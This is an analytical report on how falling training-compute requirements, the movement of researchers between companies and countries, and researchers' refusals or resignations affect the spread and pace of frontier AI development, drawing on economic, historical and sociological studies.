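MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, which falls within its range. At Epoch AI, Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and arrives at a lower figure of about 3.5-fold.

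### Why the estimates disagree

The higher estimates include more sources of improvement. Post-training can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, and that gain would appear only in the later studies. Some of the gain may not be real, because developers can prepare their models for well-known benchmarks.

Some of the apparent saving in computing power also comes from moving computation from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the company released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller reasoning model that did better with about an eleventh of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to 46-fold a year. But the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests. The extra computation matters to a company serving millions of customers, but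 hardly to someone who wants to use a dangerous capability once.

Trend lines based on only a few models can also produce absurd rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 240 million-fold, in a year. More likely, xAI had used its compute inefficiently. One level in MIRI's analysis gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, so the median is a safer guide than the average.

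The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency twofold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in small experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. A modern transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the change of design and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

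If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new methods came from building larger models, which let developers get more out of two old methods. A follower limited to small runs would then benefit less than the average rate suggests, and a cap on everyone's compute would also slow progress in efficiency. However, the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not include post-training.

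*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author disclaims expertise, argues that apart from the transformer, improvements to the core methods since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total. It attributes much of the rest to better data and to tuning software for particular chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Its most useful evidence concerns GPT-2, the model that two recent graduates copied in 2019. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it. The researcher Andrej Karpathy has since matched its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Cheaper hardware probably accounts for a factor of six. The remaining hundredfold saving is a little under twofold a year, well below most of the estimates above.

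GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so little of its history may apply to a frontier model. But it is one of the few models with actual training costs to compare over so long a period, and it shows why a rate measured over two years may not continue for seven.

### A thousandth of the compute

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach a thousandth of today's amount after ln(1000)/ln(*r*) years. It will reach a tenth of today's amount in a third of that time.

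| Yearly fall | Years to a tenth | Years to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.7 |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, would occupy about 160,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A run a thousandth that size would occupy about 160 chips for the same time. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the larger run would cost about $1 billion and the smaller about $1 million, which thousands of companies and some individuals could pay. The computation a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the slowest rate in the table, this would bring the cost down to a thousandth in 5.1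 years rather than 6.3.

Measured lags provide a rough check on the column for a tenth. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute should be two years behind if catch-up progress is threefold a year, and about seven months behind if it is 60-fold. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months on most tests. Either catch-up progress is near the top of the range, or the followers' training runs were much closer in size to the leaders' than their total budgets suggest. Epoch AI's data at least partly support the second explanation, because the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown only moderately.

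The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies to the capability in question. If the compute needed fell 16-fold in the first year and threefold each year after that, it would take 4.8 years to fall to a thousandth of the original amount, almost twice as long as at a steady 16-fold a year. The calculation also assumes that followers obtain the improved methods and data, and that a matching benchmark score means a matching capability. It leaves out the compute used for failed experiments and for running the finished model.

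This projection also assumes that the rest of the field keeps advancing. Part of the measured progress came from distilling stronger models, and part may have come from the growth of training runs. A general slowdown would weaken both, so a rate measured during a race would overstate how fast followers could advance during a slowdown.

### Reaching a level and reaching the frontier

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The "access effect" is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it requires less investment. The "performance effect" is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same investment. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made this distinction earlier for training data.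 Pilz and colleagues apply it to spending on compute, which buys more performance as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

Falling training costs can give far more people access to an AI capability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But reaching that accuracy in 2021 did not make anyone a leader in AI.

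Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower trains with 10²⁵, and both get training methods that become ten times more efficient each year. After two years, the follower can match the leader's original model. By then, the leader can use its 10²⁷ FLOP to build a model that would originally have taken 10²⁹. The follower has gained a new capability but is still behind because it has a hundredth of the leader's compute. In practice, leaders have also widened the gap by increasing their spending faster than others and keeping some of their best methods to themselves.

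The leader's advantage shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so better methods since then have mostly helped others to catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors and to spread later. Leaders may use that time to prepare defences, for instance by having their models find and repair flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even an excellent model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped to design. Leaders may also have no head start in specialised models, which can take far less computing power to train. DeepMind trained the first version of its protein model AlphaFold with about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took.

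To stay ahead, a leader needs to preserve its advantage in compute, which it can do even as its older methods spread. Preventing anyone else from building a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is harder, because the compute needed for that model keeps falling even if the frontier moves further away. A large lead doesn't protect against a rival that has already built such a model.

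In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that governments that limit training compute would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on groups of chips too small for them to monitor. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁴ after two to keep ruling out the same models. Barnett argues that compute limits would probably become unworkable if dangerous training could run on one consumer graphics chip. Governments would have twice as long to act if the compute needed fell threefold a year rather than ninefold, so restraining research on more efficient methods could give them more time even if some of it continued.

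## How researchers carry know-how between companies and countries

A developer with enough chips and a published method can still fail if nobody on its staff has trained a large model before. Some of what experienced engineers know is hard to write down, so it reaches a new company or country only when they move there. That could make this know-how easier to contain than a file, since employers can pay people to stay and governments can stop them at the border. People who consider AI research unstoppable reply that nobody can keep talented people from leaving for long.

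### What written instructions leave out

The best-known evidence that some knowledge travels only with people comes from a study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could put together a simple version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.

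The laboratories learned to build the laser through visits and telephone calls, or by taking on people from a laboratory that already had one. Even visitors missed important details because the builders did not know which ones mattered. One British laboratory received the precise curve for its electrodes as a set of equations and failed to machine them to it. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

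Some of the missing knowledge was merely secret. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contained enough for others to build the device. The study cannot separate secrets, which someone could reveal in a sentence, from skills that take time to teach. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

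In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same idea to the bomb. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original process of discovery. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists tried simply to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

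Tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. An American experiment also suggests that design is not the main obstacle. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, though they did not have to build it.

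A long halt to AI training would erode practical skill in a similar way, which would make the halt somewhat easier to maintain over time. But the code and weights of existing models would survive, and if companies kept running and adapting those models, their engineers would keep practising part of the skill.

### Which parts of AI training are tacit

A file can carry more of the know-how in AI than it could for a laser, because a follower who obtains a developer's training code can run exactly the same procedure. How much writing can convey varies with the kind of know-how, roughly as follows:

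| Know-how | How much of it writing can convey |
|---|---|
| Network design and training code | Nearly all |
| Choice and mixture of training data | Most, if the follower can obtain the same data |
| Results of failed experiments | Most, but companies rarely write them up for outsiders |
| Keeping thousands of chips working together | Some; Meta's published logbook helps, but its engineers learned by doing |
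| Judging which experiment to run next | Little |

Dario Amodei emphasised explicit know-how when he warned about industrial espionage in March 2025. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes him as saying that many of the leading companies' secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". If most valuable know-how is like this, people could pass it on in a single message without changing jobs.

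Companies nevertheless pay a great deal for people. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. This is compatible with Amodei's remark. A few lines of code may be worth $100 million because a company ran many expensive experiments to find them, but stealing those lines doesn't make the thief any better at finding new ones.

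Scientists still disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial, called its significance "moot". Its example is a dispute over the quality of sapphire for mirrors. Physicists in Moscow claimed to have measured it with a precision that Western researchers thought impossible. Laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce the result, and the disagreement bred mistrust for years. When a replication fails, the second team may lack a skill, or the original claim may be false. AI developers face less of this uncertainty once a rival's model is on sale, because they can test it.

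### Job changes between companies

Know-how that depends on people moves easily between American developers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that the start-up Thinking Machines Lab has also lost people, with Lilian Weng the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

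High pay has not stopped researchers from changing companies. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. That is $62.5 million a year, or about 180 times what a junior researcher earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. But several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Researchers also care about access to computing power and who decides what to build. Some want to sell their expertise soon because they expect AI systems to take over more of the research. If they are right, more know-how will end up in models, which companies can copy.

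Outside California, employers often use non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a competitor for a set period after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, so a researcher there can leave one company and start at a rival the next day. This could matter a great deal in such a fast-moving field, because a researcher who had to wait a year would arrive with year-old knowledge, and open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones by less than that.

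Employers in California can still sue over trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Such a suit can protect a document or a specific method, but people still take what they have learned about running experiments to their next job.

Frequent moves also interrupt projects and break up teams that have learned to work together, as Axios points out. They help followers catch up but may slow the leader that loses staff, and nobody has measured which effect is larger at the frontier.

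### What studies of hiring measure

Economists have better data on ordinary companies. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among over 16,000 American firms. They started from a standard equation for a firm's output:

*Y* = *A K*ᵅ *L*ᵝ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *A* is productivity, or how much the firm produces from a given amount of capital and labour. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. The economists found that firms produced more when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI. The benefit was two to three times as large as for other information technology, after accounting for the number of workers. It came mainly from hiring people whose previous companies had few layers of management and experimented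 rapidly, while hiring from other companies brought little benefit.

A firm that is already doing well may attract such recruits, which would produce the same pattern even if they taught it nothing. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. Stricter enforcement reduces job changes, so if it affects a firm's productivity only in that way, the differences between states can be used to estimate the effect of the moves. This is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, but the assumption is debatable because the same laws may also affect wages and where people start companies.

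A second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined each firm's place in the network of job changes across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms that received the most AI workers took 73% of them in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet the leading firms changed often. About 27% of the most central American firms dropped out of the top tenth each year, compared with under 10% in the network for other jobs.

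Li and colleagues also found that when a firm became one standard deviation more central in the network, its market value was about 2.3% higher the following year, even after they accounted for the size of its AI workforce. Firms whose centrality rose sharply gained value compared with similar firms whose centrality did not. This is still mostly an association, since the same good prospects may attract both investors and researchers to a company.

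Both studies define AI work broadly. In the second, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American firms. The results support the general claim that useful skill moves with AI workers, but they can't show whether an engineer who leaves OpenAI gives a rival the ability to build a frontier model.

Job changes also matter more as researchers leave universities for companies. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades using US Census records. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. A patent describes an invention publicly, but its owner can sue anyone who uses the invention without permission. When researchers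 publish less, rivals have to rely more on hiring them.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

Many AI researchers in the United States come from China, and some American officials fear that they will take their training home. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested this with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degrees in China, which they used as a rough sign of origin, and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

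That is a loss of just over 2% a year. With only 100 people, the share who moved to China is uncertain, and the 95% interval is about 5% to 18%. But a few people can carry a lot of know-how. One of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

The United States has been less successful at attracting the next generation. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, compared authors at two NeurIPS conferences:

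| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working or studying at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 27% of authors at American institutions had first degrees from China. By 2022 the figure was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If these percentages describe the same samples, this group made up about 16% of all authors in both years, and almost all the growth in the share of Chinese-educated authors took place outside the United States, probably mostly in China.

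NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among their authors, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. This ranking probably understates American strength at the frontier, because the leading American companies publish little of their best work.

### The people who built DeepSeek's models

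DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a strong team with mostly domestic training. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), written by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution and Stanford, examines all 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. It traces affiliations for 271 of them, 145 of whom (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China.

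If all 85 missing authors had worked abroad, the share with purely Chinese careers would fall to 41%, and if none had, it would rise to 65%. The method may also miss some time abroad. In the first version of the study, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Johnston and Zegart took their data from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. Someone who studied in the United States without publishing there could therefore appear to have worked only in China.

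Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved internationally ended up in China, while 87 of the 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed in the United States. The two studies started from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang chose people who were in the United States in 2019 and tracked where they went. Johnston and Zegart looked at where people who had helped a Chinese company write its papers had previously been, so their study was unlikely to include people who stayed in America for good.

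An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them return to China, where another 150 researchers have never left. If a Chinese company hires all 250, 40% of its staff will have American experience, even though 90% of the Chinese researchers in the United States stayed there.

DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do much of its work with people who have never trained abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

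The case is weaker evidence that a team can develop without know-how from abroad. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and their colleagues could learn from them every day. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers, a smaller share than in the whole pool. Everyone at the company could also read American papers. A team with no experienced members and no access to foreign research would be a better test, but no well-known AI developer fits that description.

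### Whether governments can hold researchers

China is trying to keep its leading AI researchers from taking their knowledge abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel overseas. Officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, rather than just their rank or employer. In 2025 the authorities had only told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

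By September 2026 the restrictions covered the spouses and children of some of these people, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Rules that took effect on 15 September also let officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The rules are public, but the accounts of individual travel restrictions come from unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are restricted.

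A government willing to restrict travel can probably keep most of the researchers on its list for some time. But it may also discourage others from bringing know-how home from abroad. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China might now be a "one way" journey. Yao Shunyu recently left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, and anyone considering a similar move now has to wonder whether they could leave again. Ambitious engineers in China may also decide to emigrate early, before they are important enough to need permission.

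The United States has mostly restricted entry instead. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced visa limits, proposals for a complete ban and long visa renewal delays. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Trump administration has since tightened visa rules further and begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government.

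If future students behaved like the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, turning away 100 of them would stop about ten from taking American training back to China, but the United States would also lose about 87 who would have stayed. Many of the 100 would probably work in China instead, with less access to American know-how but a growing number of experienced colleagues. A visa limit can therefore slow the spread of American know-how to China while enlarging China's workforce.

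Governments can keep some researchers from leaving, but doing so matters most where few people have the relevant experience. Enough people in China have now trained large models that they could teach the next group at home, even under a complete travel ban. Most other countries produce few or no notable models, so a new developer there would probably have to hire experienced people from abroad or spend years learning from its own mistakes.

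## Whether a researcher who refuses or leaves changes anything

Governments can keep some researchers from leaving a country, but they can't easily make people do research they believe is wrong. A researcher who objects to building more capable AI can turn down a job, resign, or try to persuade colleagues to stop too. People who call AI research unstoppable answer that somebody else will do the work. When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in May 2023, he said he consoled himself about his career with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, "somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

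Hinton's remark combines a causal claim with a moral one. The causal claim is about replaceability, the degree to which others make up for the lost work of a person who refuses or leaves. If replaceability is complete, the same capability arrives on the same date whoever takes part. The moral claim is that a replaceable person does nothing wrong by taking part. Evidence about jobs and discoveries is relevant only to the causal claim, and someone can accept that claim and still reject the moral one.

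### Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after Germany had given up on building a bomb.

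The United States tested its bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left, and nothing suggests that his absence delayed it. The claim that his leaving would change nothing was therefore about right, but it would not have justified staying. His reason for joining no longer existed, and others' ability to do his work gave him no new reason to stay. A researcher who leaves can also do something else with their time. Rotblat switched to medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. However, some colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos also came to Pugwash, so he might have done this work without leaving early.

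Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He does not list the argument that somebody else would have done the work. He thought most scientists there had no moral scruples about the work.

Hardly anyone at Los Alamos could have learned from Rotblat's example. Intelligence officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and although he showed that it was false, their chief insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving secret. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case therefore shows only how losing one person's labour affects a project, and can't be used to judge the effect of a researcher telling everyone why he left.

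Philosophers have made a stronger case for staying than the one Hinton gave. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their consequences, would tell George to accept because this would slow the weapons' development. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just another consideration to weigh. A consequentialist can reply that George's integrity doesn't protect the people the weapons would kill. But the argument for accepting works only if George slows the research, so it doesn't justify taking the job and doing it as well as anyone else would.

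### How much labour a refusal removes

Economists can estimate replaceability with an ordinary supply and demand model. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this model to estimate how many extra jobs exist after one person enters a field. The same reasoning applies in reverse when a person withdraws.

Suppose a field employs *Q* people. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut the number of workers they want when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work rises. When one worker withdraws, employers compete for those who remain, and pay rises by some small fraction *r*. Employers then want *dQr* fewer workers, while *sQr* additional people offer to work, so the total supply falls by 1 − *sQr*. Pay settles where the two falls are equal:

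*dQr* = 1 − *sQr*

This gives *Qr* = 1/(*d* + *s*), so employment falls by *d*/(*d* + *s*).

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Fall in employment when one worker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

When a researcher leaves and the supply elasticity is 3, slightly higher pay attracts enough newcomers to replace three-quarters of the lost labor. If the elasticity is 0.2, few people can respond to higher pay, and most of the lost labor is not replaced.

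Leading AI researchers are more like the workers with a supply elasticity of 0.2. It takes years to learn to run large experiments, and Meta's offer of $250 million to one researcher did not add anyone with the same experience to the field. Junior programmers are easier to replace because many people have similar skills and would switch jobs for better pay. But 80,000 Hours also suggests that demand tends to be inelastic in knowledge-based industries, where employers have few substitutes for people. An AI company that will pay almost anything to fill a post has a low *d*, which makes the loss smaller, as the last row of the table shows.

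A company can often replace even a famous researcher who leaves, because it can hire from its rivals. The rival then has a vacancy, so the field as a whole is still one researcher short, unless the person who left joins a competitor. Leaving a company can therefore slow capability research only if the researcher gives up that research altogether.

The formula fits some jobs badly. If many qualified applicants are waiting for a fixed number of posts, one person's refusal removes almost no labour. A refusal removes nearly a whole worker when an employer hires everyone who meets its standard and still has vacancies. Measured elasticities are also rare and inconsistent. Estimates for nurses at individual hospitals range from 0.1 to 3.8. With a *d* of 1, one nurse's withdrawal would reduce employment by 0.91 of a nurse at the lowest estimate and 0.21 at the highest.

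Even losing a whole worker may hardly affect progress. When many people work in parallel, some duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, and 1,000 equally able people work on a problem. If one withdraws and the field loses 0.83 of a worker, progress slows by about 0.04%, or three and a half hours a year. Losing someone ten times as productive would slow it by about a day and a half a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a researcher can be hard to replace and still make little difference to when the problem is solved.

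### Whether somebody else makes the discovery

Averages can miss the person whose idea opens a new line of research, but the sociologist Robert Merton argued that even such people are usually replaceable. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he described 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently, and argued that these "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with only one known author would have been multiples if other scientists working on them had not stopped when they saw the result in print. Merton still considered great scientists important, because one of them could make discoveries that would otherwise take many people. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiples.

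Several researchers independently developed backpropagation, the algorithm for adjusting a neural network's weights that Hinton helped to make famous in 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed a version in 1985. Hinton was therefore probably right that somebody else would have found it. But he was also one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest, and it is less clear who would have replaced him then.

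A list of multiples can't show that most discoveries are inevitable, because it leaves out everything that only one person found and everything that nobody found. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price demonstrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach into a tree for one of 1,000 apples. By chance, some apples attract several hands and others none. The results look much like Merton's list:

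| Independent discoverers | Discoveries on Merton's list | Apples in Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

In the same model, 368 apples each go to only one man, and another 368 go to no one. Many possible discoveries can therefore go unmade for a long time, even when researchers often make the same discovery independently.

Price's model also gives a rough estimate of how replaceable a researcher is. If an average of *m* people make each discovery and one of them refuses, the chance that somebody else makes it is 1 − *e*^(−*m*). That is 63% when *m* is 1 and 95% when *m* is 3. A researcher who abandons an obvious next step will probably change nothing, because dozens of other teams are trying it. Keeping quiet about an unfashionable idea may delay it for years.

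### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The sudden death of a scientist is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether researchers can be replaced. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They excluded deaths that were foreseeable to colleagues, who might already have adjusted. They then followed the scientists' co-authors at American medical schools, a total of 5,267 pairs of scientist and co-author.

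The collaborators' output might have changed anyway with age or the fashions of the field, so the economists matched them with co-authors of stars who had not died, based on their careers, publication records and histories of collaboration. Compared with this group, the bereaved collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was larger for people who worked on topics close to the star's, but not for those whose star had been well connected to the agency that funds most of this research. The collaborators therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than help with funding.

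These results suggest that leading scientists are hard for their colleagues to replace, but they do not show what happens to the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the deaths of 452 leading scientists, some after long illnesses. They identified the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked from the subject keywords and wording of articles, regardless of who wrote them. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had survived.

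After a star scientist died, collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the affected subfields, according to Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field*. That is much larger than the 5–8% fall in their overall output, probably because it leaves out their work on other topics. An earlier version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* reports that articles by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average, and the subfield's total output rose by around 5%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and wrote an unusually large share of the papers that later became highly cited. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive, though the stars don't seem to have blocked them by controlling grants or journals.

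A life scientist who quit in order to slow a subfield might therefore have sped it up. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, such as high-energy physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI is much more like high-energy physics than biomedicine. An outsider with a new idea for training models can't try it at full scale without a very large number of chips, so fewer people can take a departing researcher's place. But a large company already employs hundreds of people who know the researcher's project, and it can assign one of them to it the next day. The drop in collaborators' output probably applies to AI more than the rise in outsiders' papers does, but nobody has measured either at a frontier developer. Both studies count publications and citations, so they don't measure how long any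 particular discovery was delayed.

### Resignations over safety

Researchers who resign usually keep working, and where they go matters as much as their leaving. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety, founded Anthropic, which became another frontier developer.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. The company dissolved the team they had led together, and Leike joined Anthropic within the month. Four months after the resignations, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Their leaving caused no visible delay, though o1 might have come sooner if they had stayed.

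Most of the people who have resigned over safety worked on safety or policy rather than capabilities, so capability research lost few people when they left. Their departures may also have made their companies less careful. This is the best practical argument for staying, and it is the same as George's. It depends on the company listening to its safety staff, which Leike said OpenAI had increasingly failed to do.

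A departing researcher's knowledge can matter more than their labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' shares and released most of them from the promise. OpenAI could hire another governance researcher, but the new hire could not tell the public what Kokotajlo had seen. His refusal left former employees freer to speak but did not change how fast the company developed its models.

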